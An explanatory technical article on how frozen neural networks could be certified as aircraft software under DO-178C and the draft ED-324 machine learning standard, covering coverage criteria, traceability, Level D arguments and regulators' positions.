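# Certifying a neural network as flight software under DO-178C and DO-330

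## How flight software is certified and what a frozen neural network is

An aviation authority must approve the software of a civil aircraft, including any neural network, before the aircraft enters service. Nearly all such approvals rest on DO-178C, a standard designed for programs that people write line by line from requirements. A neural network is instead produced by a training program, which adjusts a large set of numbers, the weights, until the network's answers match a collection of examples. If engineers fix the weights permanently after training, they have a frozen network, which is a set sequence of multiplications, additions and comparisons. A programmer can write that sequence in C, as inference code, and put it through the same process as any other flight program. A companion standard, DO-330, covers the software tools that help to produce or check flight software.

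DO-178C works well for an applicant who wants to show that the code computes the trained function correctly. To show that the trained function is the right one for the job, the applicant has to rely heavily on work done outside the standard.

### What a regulator does with DO-178C

DO-178C's full title is *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*. RTCA, an American standards body, wrote it jointly with its European counterpart EUROCAE, which publishes the same text as ED-12C. The first DO-178 dates from 1982. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study that reconstructs the standard's implicit argument, describes the 1992 version as a complete rewrite. It describes the current version, from 2011, as only an update of that one, so the approach is still essentially that of 1992.

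The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognises DO-178C in a circular, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), as an acceptable but not mandatory way of complying with the airworthiness rules. An applicant who chooses it has to follow it in all applicable respects. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has the same position in *AMC 20-115D* (2017). An alternative must give equivalent software safety, and the agency must approve it for the particular product. In practice, DO-178C is the primary document by which the authorities approve commercial aerospace software (Pothon and Ochem, *AdaCore Technologies for Airborne Software*, 2025).

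The standard consists mostly of objectives, which are results the applicant has to show. It leaves the method open (Umer, 2025, *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development*). The objectives cover planning, development, verification, configuration management (control over which version of everything is in use), quality assurance and dealings with the authority. The applicant sets out at the start how the project will meet them, and at the end summarizes what the team did and found. In between, specialists acting for the authority audit the project at four stages, according to *DO-178C demystified*, a briefing from LDRA, which makes verification tools.

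### Levels A to E

How many objectives apply depends on the harm a failure could do. That judgement comes from outside DO-178C. System engineers, working under a separate standard called ARP4754B, assess what a failure of each function could do to the aircraft and the people in it, and the worst outcome sets the software level. A flight control computer is typically Level A. Rapita Systems, another toolmaker, gives these totals:

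| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 |

The biggest increase in requirements is between Level D and Level C. In Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction, a Level D applicant has to show that the software's requirements follow from the system's, and that the finished program meets them. The other Level D requirements are mostly for supporting practices such as version control. Level C also requires an examination of the detailed design and the source code, which Level D does not.

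Level B adds only seven objectives to those of Level C: three about compatibility with the target computer, three about whether the design and code are verifiable, and one about test coverage. It also makes a dozen existing checks harder by requiring someone other than the item's author to perform them. Level A adds the last two objectives, a stricter measure of test coverage and a check on any code the compiler has inserted.

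DO-178C's 71 objectives establish that the software meets its requirements, but none of them measures safety. Holloway and Graydon argue that safety depends on a separate process having put everything needed for safety into those requirements. If that process fails, a team can follow DO-178C faithfully and still correctly implement bad requirements. This dependence is awkward for neural networks because engineers tend to use them when they cannot write the function down in full, as with recognising an aircraft in a camera image.

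### One function, from requirement to test

*A formal experiment to assess the efficacy of certification standards* (2014) divides DO-178 development into four processes: requirements, design, coding and integration. Each process turns the previous one's output into something closer to a running program, and the applicant must verify each process's output against its input.

Suppose an aircraft has software that opens the cabin doors. The system requirement is that the doors must not open in flight. From it the software team derives a high-level requirement, a statement of what the software must do: command the doors open when the crew has ordered it and the aircraft is on the ground, and at no other time. The design process refines this into a low-level requirement, with enough detail for a programmer to write code directly: set `open_doors` to 1 if `open_ordered` and `plane_landed` are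 both true, and to 0 otherwise. The source code is then short:

```c
open_doors = 0;
if (open_ordered && plane_landed)
    open_doors = 1;
```

A compiler translates these lines into object code, the processor's own instructions, and the integration process loads it onto the aircraft's computer. Testers write tests from the requirements rather than the code. For example, they command the doors to open on the ground, where the output should be 1, and in flight, where it should be 0.

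The team also records links between all these items, in both directions. A reviewer can follow the links from a requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and a missing link means something is unfinished. The reviewer can also trace a line of code back to the requirement that justifies it. A line with no requirement behind it is unintended functionality, which the team has to explain or remove.

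A worked example at Level B shows that links alone prove little. Zrelli, Misson and colleagues (2025) developed software to steer drones away from other traffic, described in *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance*. They linked each high-level requirement to its system requirement, then wrote all the high-level requirements in Alloy, a language for logical models that a computer can search for counterexamples. The search found a case in which the software detected a threat but no avoidance manoeuvre followed. One requirement was vague about when a manoeuvre should start, and another gave no order of priority when several threats appeared at once, although both were already linked to system requirements. The team reworded them and added two more requirements, after which the counterexample disappeared. The project did not fully implement the integration phase,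 so it illustrates the upper part of the chain better than the end.

### Three measures of coverage

Structural coverage measures how much of a program's code the requirements-based tests have run, since tests can pass without running all of it. DO-178C uses three grades of structural coverage.

Level C and above require statement coverage, which means that the tests execute every statement at least once. Level B adds decision coverage. A decision is the whole true-or-false expression that determines which branch the program takes, here `open_ordered && plane_landed`, and the tests must make it true at least once and false at least once. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. Conditions are the elementary parts of a decision, and the tests must show that each one independently affects the outcome. This is usually shown with a pair of tests for each condition that differ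 only in that condition and give different outcomes.

The door has two conditions and so four possible tests:

| Test | `open_ordered` | `plane_landed` | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | open |
| 2 | true | false | closed |
| 3 | false | true | closed |
| 4 | false | false | closed |

Test 1 alone achieves statement coverage. Tests 1 and 4 together achieve decision coverage. MC/DC requires tests 1, 2 and 3, because tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the aircraft has landed, and tests 1 and 3 differ only in whether the crew gave the order.

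If the programmer typed "or" where the requirement has "and", tests 1 and 4 would still pass and still achieve full decision coverage, even though the program would open the doors in flight if the crew commanded it. Test 2, which MC/DC requires, exposes the mistake. MC/DC needs only n + 1 tests for a decision with n conditions, while trying every combination would take 2ⁿ, so six conditions need 7 tests instead of 64.

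Pothon and Ochem insist that coverage is a check on whether the tests are complete, never the purpose of testing. A neural network's code contains hardly any decisions, so this check reveals very little. Pothon and Ochem also explain the extra Level A objective to verify code that the compiler adds. For example, if a variable may hold only values from 1 to 10, an Ada compiler may insert a range check whenever the program assigns to it. The object code then contains a branch that is not in the source, and someone has to verify it. A tool that replaces a manual step needs its own qualification under DO-330 if nobody checks its output.

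### A neural network as arithmetic

A simple network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x and produces another list y by the same rule:

y = s(Wx + b)

W is a table of weights with one row for each output number, and b is a list of constants called biases. The activation function s acts on each number separately. A common choice is ReLU, s(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If s were linear, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear formula.

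Take a network with two inputs, a ReLU layer of two neurons (one per row of W), and a single output with no activation function. Let the rows of the first layer be (1, −1) and (−1, 2), with biases 0.5 and 0. Let the output have weights (2, 4) and bias −1. For the input (3, 1):

- first neuron: 1·3 − 1·1 + 0.5 = 2.5, which ReLU keeps
- second neuron: −1·3 + 2·1 + 0 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0
- output: 2·2.5 + 4·0 − 1 = 4

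For the input (1, 3), the two neurons give 0 and 5, and the output is 19. For either input, the computer performs six multiplications, six additions and two comparisons with zero. Networks for real tasks differ from this one mainly in size, and sometimes in how their layers are connected.

The network's arithmetic is easy to follow, but its purpose is hard to see because none of the nine parameters comes from a specific requirement. In the door program, a reviewer can point to the reason for each condition. Ordinary tracing from requirement to code stops at the network's weights. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, consider it practically impossible to map individual weights to the functions a trained network performs.

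### Training, inference and three kinds of determinism

Training finds the weights, usually from a large set of examples with known answers. Inference applies the finished network to a new input, as in the calculation above. In *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, engineers at the aviation company Xwing, list five things that determine a network's output: the training code, the initial weights, the training data, the inference code and the current input. In flight, only the input changes. Both they and Dmitriev and colleagues exclude networks that keep learning in flight, because the network in use would no longer be the one that was verified.

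A frozen neural network involves no randomness in operation, although people often object that neural networks are non-deterministic and so do not belong in an aircraft. Chance does enter training, which commonly starts from random weights and uses the examples in random order, so two runs can produce different networks. It also enters chatbots, where a separate step draws the next word at random based on the network's scores. Inference code that multiplies a camera image by a table of constants does neither. Part of the confusion is that "deterministic" can mean three things, and freezing guarantees only one of them outright.

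That one is fixed weights. The numbers in memory are the same on every flight, and the same as on the day of approval.

The same executable on the same processor produces bit-for-bit identical output from the same input, provided that it performs its operations in the same order and draws no random numbers. With a different compiler or processor, the last digits may differ because of rounding.

Another property is bounded running time, a guarantee that the answer always arrives before a deadline. The upper limit, called the worst-case execution time, depends on the code and the hardware as much as on the network. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (Pearce, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes a network with 24,320 connections that steers a small autonomous racing car and must deliver a command every 100 milliseconds. The researchers' tool turned the network into plain C, with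 loops of known length and no operating system underneath. For a 50 MHz processor designed to have predictable timing, analysis of the program using fixed-point numbers gave an upper limit of 82.83 milliseconds, within the deadline. With floating-point numbers, the calculated limit rose to 3,235 milliseconds, largely because floating-point operations are hard to time in advance, so the deadline could no longer be guaranteed.

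The same team compared their plain C code with TensorFlow Lite, a popular program for running networks on small devices, on a Raspberry Pi computer. TensorFlow Lite was about ten times faster on average for this network, but its slowest run in a million took 2.27 milliseconds, against 1.40 for the C code. These are only the slowest runs observed, and slower ones may exist. Proving an upper limit on the running time requires code simple enough to analyse. Popular frameworks are generally too complex for this because they have their own runtime systems and optimisations for average speed.

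### What freezing leaves open

Freezing a neural network lets engineers do much of what DO-178C requires. Because the network no longer changes, they can put it under version control, review its code, repeat any test and get the same answer, and know that the aircraft carries the network they tested.

Freezing a network gives no evidence that the learned function is correct on untested inputs. Checking the arithmetic confirms that the small network above turns (3, 1) into 4, but whether 4 is the right answer depends on what the network is for. A frozen network that labels an image of a cloud as an aircraft will repeat the error every time it receives that image. A correct label for one image also doesn't guarantee a correct label for a similar one, because, as Gariel and colleagues warn, a network's output can change suddenly between two nearly identical images.

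There are far too many possible images to test them all, so the proposed approach is statistical. Developers list the conditions in which the system will operate, such as weather, time of day and the kinds of aircraft it may meet, and set maximum rates of false alarms and missed detections. They then test the frozen network on a certification dataset that comes from separate flights and was not used in training. Acceptable performance on that dataset is meant to imply acceptable performance in service, but the inference fails if the dataset leaves out conditions that the aircraft will meet.

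## The argument that a trained network already meets DO-178C at Level D

Dmitriev and colleagues went through DO-178C one objective at a time for a neural network at Level D, the level for software whose failure would have only minor effects. They concluded that an applicant can use ordinary methods to meet every objective that applies. They hoped this would let low-criticality networks fly under the existing rules, because a dedicated standard for machine learning might take many years to write. Their conclusion for Level D conflicts with the view on which Gariel and colleagues built their framework, that DO-178 does not work for neural networks.

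### The trained network as a design model

The analysis covers only the neural network. The software around it, such as the operating system and the drivers, follows DO-178C as usual. The network doesn't learn in flight. The FAA's AI safety roadmap distinguishes this kind of "learned" AI from "learning" AI.

Dmitriev and colleagues' most important assumption is that training happens at system level, before DO-178C applies. System engineers train the network and hand it to the software team as a finished item, so the software team never has to explain how the weights were produced.

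In DO-178C's terms, the frozen network takes the place of the low-level requirements. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) quotes the standard's definition of these as requirements "from which Source Code can be directly implemented without further information". The network fits that wording almost literally, since a programmer who has the formula for each layer and all the weights can write the inference code. At most, the programmer also needs a few conventional requirements, such as a specification of the matrix routines.

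The precedent comes from DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C for model-based development. In that way of working, engineers describe a function as an executable model, often a block diagram, and derive the code from it. Dmitriev and colleagues follow an example in DO-331 that reflects common industry practice: the system engineers deliver such a design model to the software team. Under DO-331, the rules for high-level requirements then apply to whatever requirements the engineers developed the model from. Beside the cabin-door program, the chain looks like this:

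| DO-178C item | Door program | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| System requirement | The doors must not open in flight | Text saying what the network must recognise, in which conditions and how reliably |
| High-level requirement | Command the doors open only when the crew has ordered it and the aircraft is on the ground | The same text |
| Low-level requirement | Set `open_doors` to 1 if both inputs are true | The trained network |
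| Source code | Three lines of C | The inference code |

A neural network, like a block diagram, expresses the behaviour the engineers want, and they can run it on test data before any flight code exists. But an engineer can give a reason for each block in a diagram, whereas a training program sets a weight to a certain value because that value reduced an error score.

### The objectives at Level D

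Half of the 26 objectives at Level D concern planning, configuration management, quality assurance and dealings with the authority. Dmitriev and colleagues consider these much the same for any technology, although the applicant has to describe the network's peculiarities in the plans. The other 13 concern development and verification, and an applicant would meet 11 of them as follows:

| Objective | How an applicant meets it |
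|---|---|
| High-level requirements exist | Write the requirements for the network as ordinary text before training it |
| The safety assessment receives any derived requirements (those that don't follow from a higher one) | Pass them on as usual |
| A software architecture exists | Treat the network as a single component, and design the rest as usual |
| The object code exists and runs on the target computer | Compile and load it as usual |
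| High-level requirements comply with the system requirements | Automatic, because they are the same text |
| High-level requirements trace to the system requirements | Automatic, for the same reason |
| High-level requirements are accurate and consistent | Review the text |
| The object code complies with the high-level requirements | Test it with normal inputs |
| The object code is robust | Test it with abnormal inputs |
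| The object code is compatible with the target computer | Run integration tests on the aircraft's hardware |
| The tests cover the high-level requirements | Check that every requirement has tests |

Of the remaining two, one concerns isolating software components of different levels from each other. Dmitriev and colleagues set it aside because they consider only Level D software. The other concerns separately loaded data files, which they avoid using.

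The table is appealing because it contains nothing unusual. But the software requirements agree with the system requirements only because the same text is used for both, so nearly all the evidence about the network comes from running it on test inputs.

In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel applied the same list to an experimental network that finds airport signs in camera images. Their one important change was to count the training images as part of the high-level requirements and review them for accuracy, consistency and agreement with the text. This makes sense, since the network's behavior depends more on the images than on the text. It also produces an odd sort of requirement, because the network may get some images wrong and still pass if its average precision is above 95%, while a handwritten program that broke one requirement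 in twenty would fail.

They also left some Level D objectives undone. They tested on a PC and never loaded the code onto an aircraft computer, reasoning that this step is the same as for any other software. The procedure may be the same, but a different processor can round numbers differently, and Gariel and colleagues want a check that the executable behaves identically to the model the developers evaluated. The group's slides, *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications*, describe all Level D objectives as "satisfied or justified", which is more accurate than "satisfied" alone.

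### Weights in the code or in a separate file

A programmer can write the weights into the source code as constants. For the first layer of the small network in the previous section, that would be:

```c
static const float W1[2][2] = {{1, -1}, {-1, 2}};
static const float b1[2]    = {0.5, 0};
```

The compiler can build these numbers into the executable, or the program can read them from a separate file. DO-178C calls such a file a Parameter Data Item (PDI), meaning data that influences what the software does without changing the executable. Configuration tables and databases are typical PDIs.

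Dmitriev and colleagues reject storing the weights in a separate file. Developers usually do store them apart from the code, and Aravantinos and Diehl class them as values in memory, since training changes the numbers and leaves the code alone. But an objective that applies even at Level D requires such a file to be correct and complete, and to meet it the applicant would have to verify everything the program does as a result of the file's contents. That is practical for a handful of settings, but a network's weights determine the entire learned function, and Dmitriev and colleagues consider the task impossible for a large network. They don't state the alternative, but it can only be to write the weights into the code as constants.

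The two versions of the program perform the same arithmetic and produce the same errors. Compiling the weights as constants avoids a difficult objective but provides no more information about the network. Its one practical benefit is that changing a weight requires building a new executable, so the change goes through the normal process.

### Traceability, coverage and verification of the model

Dmitriev and colleagues name three obstacles to certifying a neural network under DO-178C. The best known is traceability, since requirements can be traced to the code but not to the weights.

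Aravantinos and Diehl argue that a neural network has no low-level requirements, because engineers use one when they have failed to break a function down into smaller steps. If engineers could write low-level requirements for recognising a pedestrian, they could program those steps by hand and would not need the network. Something else therefore has to stand in for the requirements. Aravantinos and Diehl propose the training data, the network's architecture and the "learning configuration", which includes the error measure, the training settings and the random seeds.

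Dmitriev and colleagues treat the trained network itself as the low-level requirements. This fits the wording of the definition, but low-level requirements are also meant to let someone check that the design follows from the requirements above them, and a table of weights can't do that. Aravantinos and Diehl have the stronger argument about purpose, but an applicant at Level D only needs to satisfy the wording.

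They also suggest links that people could follow. One set connects each training image to a part of a "domain coverage model", which divides the operating conditions into cases such as one-way streets and roundabouts. Another connects each version of the network to the previous version and its test score, so that a reviewer can see why the engineers made each change. They concede that a developer could cheat by submitting only the final version and claiming it was the first attempt. Their paper includes the reviews from a safety conference that rejected it. One reviewer objected that tracing requirements to training data gives no confidence that the trained network will fulfil them. This objection is correct and applies equally to a review of training images.

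Links of this sort can still expose gaps in the data. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) tagged their image files with the conditions named in the data requirements and used a tool to count the files for each condition. It found 228 for fair weather and 48 for snow.

The second obstacle is coverage. From Level C upwards, the applicant must show that the tests cover the low-level requirements, which is impossible when nobody can read those requirements. The tests must also cover the structure of the code, which is far too easy. Suppose the small network's code applies ReLU in a loop, with one `if` that replaces negative numbers with zero. For the input (3, 1), one neuron gives 2.5 and the other gives −1, so this single test executes every statement and takes the `if` both ways. The test therefore achieves full structural coverage while checking almost nothing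 about the weights.

The third obstacle is verifying the model. Level C requires checks that the low-level requirements are accurate and consistent, which engineers normally make by reading them. DO-331 lets an applicant run a design model on test cases instead. Dmitriev and colleagues think this could satisfy most of the objectives for verifying low-level requirements, provided that someone also verifies that the test data are correct and complete. They accept that it does not solve the problems of traceability and coverage.

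All three obstacles disappear at Level D because DO-178C has no Level D objectives for low-level requirements or structural coverage. Dmitriev and colleagues place the network where those objectives would otherwise apply. The same reasoning works for a network built into a custom chip, since DO-254, the hardware counterpart of DO-178C, does not require traceability of low-level requirements at Level D either.

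At Level C the obstacles return. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev and colleagues examined 23 further objectives from DO-178C and DO-331. They met 14 directly, and covered four about testing the executable by testing the model instead. For the other five they appeal to the system's architecture, in which two networks of different design, trained on different data, run side by side and a monitor blocks the output if they disagree. These five include tracing the low-level requirements, covering them with tests and covering the statements of the code. (One of the five doesn't seem to belong there. It concerns how data and control pass between software components, and their own table says that ordinary analysis could meet it, though they did not carry that analysis out.)

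The architecture lowers each network to Level D, where the difficult objectives no longer apply, but the second network doesn't make the first more traceable. This approach may be hard to use in Europe. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA allows no reduction in level simply because a network is part of a larger system.

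### What a team must keep to reproduce the network

Once the training data count as requirements, the path from requirement to code runs through a training run, and the team has to be able to show what happened in it. To rebuild the flight program, a team needs only the weights, the inference code and the compiler. To show that those weights really came from the data that people reviewed, it has to be able to repeat the training. Gariel and colleagues would record the following for every model:

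- the version of the training code, including every library it depends on
- the random seeds and the initial weights
- the datasets for training and evaluation
- the scores from the evaluation

They say a team can use this information to retrain the network and reproduce it byte for byte. In their project, they also had to switch on deterministic operations for the training GPUs and prepare and group the images in a fixed way. Their system records the versions of the code, data, libraries, processors and drivers at the start of each training job, because any of these can change the result.

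Datasets need more care than code because, although the images themselves stay the same, people correct the labels, add new flights and remove pictures from cameras no longer in use. Gariel and colleagues therefore track labels and datasets as separate items, each with its own history, and use a digital fingerprint to detect any alteration. Git, the usual version-control program, handles large numbers of images poorly, so they and the Munich group use an extension called DVC, which stores the images on a server and a small text file pointing to them in Git. Dmitriev and colleagues also kept the data for their two networks in separate repositories so that images could not leak from one to the other.

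Engineers sometimes compress a network after training, for example by removing connections or storing the weights with fewer digits. The network that flies is then a different function from the trained one. Gariel and colleagues want the team to repeat the evaluation on the compressed version or show that the difference stays within acceptable limits.

Dmitriev and colleagues expect no difficulty in principle here, because DO-178C's configuration objectives apply to any kind of data. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) suggests that applicants could extend DO-200B, a standard for handling aeronautical data, to training data.

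### Whether system-level training solves the problem

An applicant who does everything described so far shows the authority that the requirements are clear, that each one has tests and that the program passed them, but not how the network will behave on untested inputs.

The coverage objective at Level D requires tests for each requirement but doesn't specify how many. For a requirement that a network classify at least 95% of images correctly, one test image would satisfy the objective but would be very weak evidence that the network meets the requirement. A network that is right exactly 95% of the time would classify n random images correctly in a row with probability 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. So the applicant needs 59 images without an error to be 95% confident that the network meets the requirement. The images must also be a random sample of what the aircraft will encounter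 in service, and DO-178C has no objective that covers this.

Handwritten programs need few tests because one input can represent a whole class of inputs that the code treats alike. DO-178C's normal-range testing relies on this. In their case study, Dmitriev and colleagues call the method impractical for neural networks because nobody can tell which inputs a network treats alike. They raise the point when discussing Levels A to C, but it applies equally at Level D, where their argument depends most on normal-range tests.

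Moving training to the system level doesn't fill the gap, because the standard for that level has no better way to assess it. Dmitriev and colleagues found that the objectives of ARP4754A, the predecessor of ARP4754B, treat each component as a black box, so a network can meet them as well as any other component can. The objectives therefore don't cover choosing training data or measuring performance on new inputs. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee drafting the new machine learning standard lists both ARP4754B and DO-178C among the standards that don't address functions specified by data.

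The Aerospace Industries Association's *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024) makes a similar point about security. Its working group warns against assuming that a nearly defect-free implementation is sufficient, because the training data and the development environment are also sources of risk. Someone who tampers with the data can corrupt a network even if its code has no defects.

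Dmitriev and colleagues would probably answer that Level D covers only minor failures. In the Level D version of their sign reader, the system reads signs aloud to a pilot who can see them and keeps full control of the aircraft. They could add that the network gets no special treatment, since at Level D, DO-178C doesn't require anyone to examine the detailed design or source code of a handwritten program either.

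This defence is good but limited. Whoever writes a program by hand normally understands it, even if no objective demands this, and can find the fault when something goes wrong. Leaving the design unexamined is therefore riskier for a network than for a handwritten program. The defence also holds only if the safety assessment was right to classify the failure as minor, and it does not apply at Level C.

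### Later attempts at low criticality

Regulators have not adopted the objective-by-objective argument as it stands. According to the abstract of a talk on the same case study, *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications Part II*, machine learning has no recognised means of compliance, even at low criticality. Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues also aim at low-criticality systems in *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025), but they start from the view that DO-178C does not fully cover machine learning. Paul, Prince and colleagues, in a report for the FAA, base their safety argument on a small set of "overarching properties" instead of the list of objectives.

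The premise about frozen networks has been more widely accepted. Aerospace America's *Myths Busted* reports that a panel including Kim Wasson of Joby and Robert Voros of Merlin, two companies working on new kinds of aircraft and automated flight, dismissed as a myth the idea that all AI is non-deterministic. Few specialists now dispute that a frozen network is as deterministic as ordinary software, but they disagree about how much that settles.

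The closest thing to a practical trial is Recommended Cruise Level, a Level D function from Collins Aerospace that suggests efficient altitudes to the pilot. It uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, describe how the company took it to the FAA through an issue paper, which the agency uses to settle certification questions that its existing rules leave open. Collins submitted test results, a description of the network and its operating conditions, and an account of how it had collected the training data and trained the network. Collins and the FAA agreed on a means of compliance, which the FAA approved.

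The case supports Dmitriev and colleagues' main point, since a Level D network got through the existing process. However, the evidence included the training data and the training procedure, which the software team would not handle under their arrangement. Collins also had an advantage over developers of an image classifier because its network imitates a known algorithm, so engineers can in principle calculate the right answer for any input and compare it with the network's output.

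## The draft machine learning standard ED-324 and the rules around it

Collins Aerospace and the FAA had to work out together what evidence a neural network needs, because no standard for learned functions existed. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, the engineering society behind ARP4754B, is now writing one. The draft is numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It leaves DO-178C unchanged and adds a layer above it for choosing data, training the network and checking what it has learned, the work that Dmitriev and colleagues moved to system level.

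### Why the committee wanted a new standard

The committee, formed in 2019, first checked whether the existing standards were adequate. SAE International published the result in 2021 as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, usually called the Statement of Concerns. It reviews the current standards for aerospace software, hardware and systems and outlines what a new standard would need.

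SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting, traces the certification problem to three assumptions behind the existing standards. These standards assume that engineers work from knowledge they write down as requirements and models, that people design the software for other people who can read and audit it, and that source code traces back to functional requirements. With machine learning, data replace written knowledge, people can't directly understand the design, and the machine produces the lowest level of that design without any direct link to what the function is for.

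Bezzecchi and colleagues list further worries from the Statement of Concerns. Gaps in the training data can cause unintended behaviour that conventional verification is poor at finding. Engineers also describe a network's performance in probabilities, while the conventional systems that receive its output are deterministic. The committee's concerns are mostly about where the numbers in the network's formula come from, and hardly any are about the inference code, which is short and follows that formula.

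### Two Vs and the description that joins them

ED-324 draws development as a W, which joins two of the V diagrams that engineers usually use for conventional development. The left arm of a V runs down from requirements through design to code, and the right arm runs up through tests, first of the parts and then of the whole.

For a network that recognises other aircraft in camera images, the team starts the first V by writing requirements, including the operating conditions and acceptable error rates. It collects and labels images, divides them into training, validation and test sets, and trains the network. Going back up the V, it checks that the datasets and the trained network meet their respective requirements. The committee calls the resulting confidence "learning assurance". It is the counterpart of ordinary development assurance, but covers errors in the data and training as well as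 in requirements and design.

In the second V, the team prepares the verified network to run on an aircraft. They write the inference code under DO-178C or build the network into hardware under DO-254, then integrate and test the result.

The two Vs meet at what ED-324 calls the ML Model Description. It records the frozen network exactly enough for a programmer to implement it without consulting the people who trained it. For the small network with two inputs, it would give the two layers and their order, list the nine parameters, and state that ReLU applies only to the first layer. It would also need to specify the number format, because a weight of 0.1 has no exact binary form and two programmers could otherwise follow the same description but store slightly different networks.

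This division of labour leaves most of the familiar process in place:

| Work | Standard that covers it |
|---|---|
| System requirements and safety assessment | ARP4754B and its companions, with extra considerations from ED-324 |
| Requirements for the learned function, datasets, training, checks on the trained network | ED-324 |
| Moving the trained network to the aircraft's software or hardware architecture without losing its performance | ED-324 |
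| Writing, reviewing and testing the inference code | DO-178C |
| Designing custom hardware | DO-254 |

The model description partly solves the traceability problem that returns at Level C. A reviewer can trace each loop in the code to a layer in the description, but evidence about the data and the trained network's performance has to make up for the missing link between weights and requirements.

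Bezzecchi and colleagues add that a team cannot verify the fidelity of the implemented network to the trained one by looking at software and hardware items separately, and has to assess it after integration. For example, one program might scale the camera image and another run the network. Each could pass its own tests while the pair gives different answers from the model in the training software. This fidelity is called semantics preservation, and two helicopter projects have tried to measure it.

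EASA's guidance also uses a W but splits it differently, with one V covering system design and verification and the other covering data, training and validation.

### The ML constituent

ED-324 applies to the machine learning constituent, which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need to run. The applicant treats the constituent "as a single entity for assurance purposes".

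Including the data processing closes a loophole. A network that recognises aircraft receives an image that another routine has cropped, scaled and converted into numbers. If that routine scales brightness differently in flight and in training, the network can give wrong answers even if its weights are perfect.

A constituent can contain whole software and hardware items, such as an image-processing program and a separate chip that runs the network, or it can be only part of one item, such as a network inside a larger conventional program. In both cases, its boundary marks where ordinary system development ends and the machine learning process begins. Bezzecchi and colleagues compare this extra layer to DO-297, which does a similar job for integrated modular avionics, the shared computers that host several aircraft functions.

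### What the first issue covers

The August 2025 draft covered only supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers, and only networks that do not change in service. It went no higher than Level C, or the equivalent levels for air traffic control equipment on the ground. An applicant therefore cannot use ED-324 for a function that the safety assessment puts at Level A or B, which rules out a flight control computer. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee could not agree on initial guidance for the two highest levels.

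The committee plans to cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in a second issue. Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation hopes for something between static and self-learning systems, in which a manufacturer could periodically replace a frozen model without full recertification. According to *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), Durand thinks regulators and industry still have to define how that would work.

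The first issue also excludes information security and human factors. The committee has started separate work on both, but the planned reports only assess the concerns. Applicants will need other guidance on threats such as tampering with training data.

According to the slides, a frozen network is software once deployed, and it is either "correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". A correct model may still have open problem reports, which are records of known defects that remain at approval. The committee classes the supporting sensors, graphics processors and memory as random hardware, meaning that, unlike a frozen network, they can fail by chance.

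The all-or-nothing wording seems strange for a network that may misread one sign in twenty, but the same slides equate safety in machine learning with performance at agreed thresholds and an accepted amount of error. A model is then correct if it meets its threshold, and misread signs are a defect only if there are too many. This is a reasonable way to fit a network into a software process, but the hard part becomes choosing the threshold and getting good test data.

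EUROCAE's page for the working group, *Artificial Intelligence*, still describes AI as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", unlike other avionics software. This is not fully consistent with the draft, because the description best applies to networks that keep learning in service, which the draft's scope excludes.

### A schedule that keeps moving

In mid-2025, EUROCAE gave 31 December 2025 as the target for publishing ED-324. By August the committee had moved the date to June 2026. SAE's first ballot had closed on 7 April 2025, and the committee was working through about 1,800 comments. The public consultation announced in EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) ran from 1 August to mid-September. SAE planned a second ballot for March 2026.

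ED-324 also missed its June date. EUROCAE now lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026, though it could well be delayed again. EUROCAE lists the working group's next meeting for 7 December 2026.

The standard's title has become more modest since the 2025 consultation, with "Development and Assurance considerations" replacing "Process Standard for Development and Certification Approval". The report of use cases, meant to show how to apply the standard, has slipped by a year, from the second quarter of 2026 to 30 June 2027. If EUROCAE meets its December target for the standard, the first applicants will get the examples six months after the standard itself.

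DO-178C matters because the FAA and EASA formally recognise it, and ED-324 would still need the same recognition after it is published. Both agencies take part in the committee but have reservations.

EASA worried mainly that the standard would not be ready in time to support the aviation rules for AI that the EU's AI Act requires the agency to write. EASA also wants the standard to keep covering both aircraft and air traffic management, and to reflect practice across a wide range of companies.

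The FAA's objection goes deeper. It thinks ED-324 concentrates too much on how developers build a network and too little on evaluating the network they deploy. It expects applicants to write requirements, and then supply evidence, for six characteristics, which Bezzecchi and colleagues describe roughly as follows:

- precision: how closely the outputs agree with the expected outputs in the data
- behaviour: what the model does inside its intended operating conditions, and what it does outside them
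- expected error: a statistical estimate of the error in use
- confidence: a statistical assessment of how good the model's output is
- sensitivity: how much the output changes when the input changes slightly
- data completeness: whether the data cover all the valid inputs

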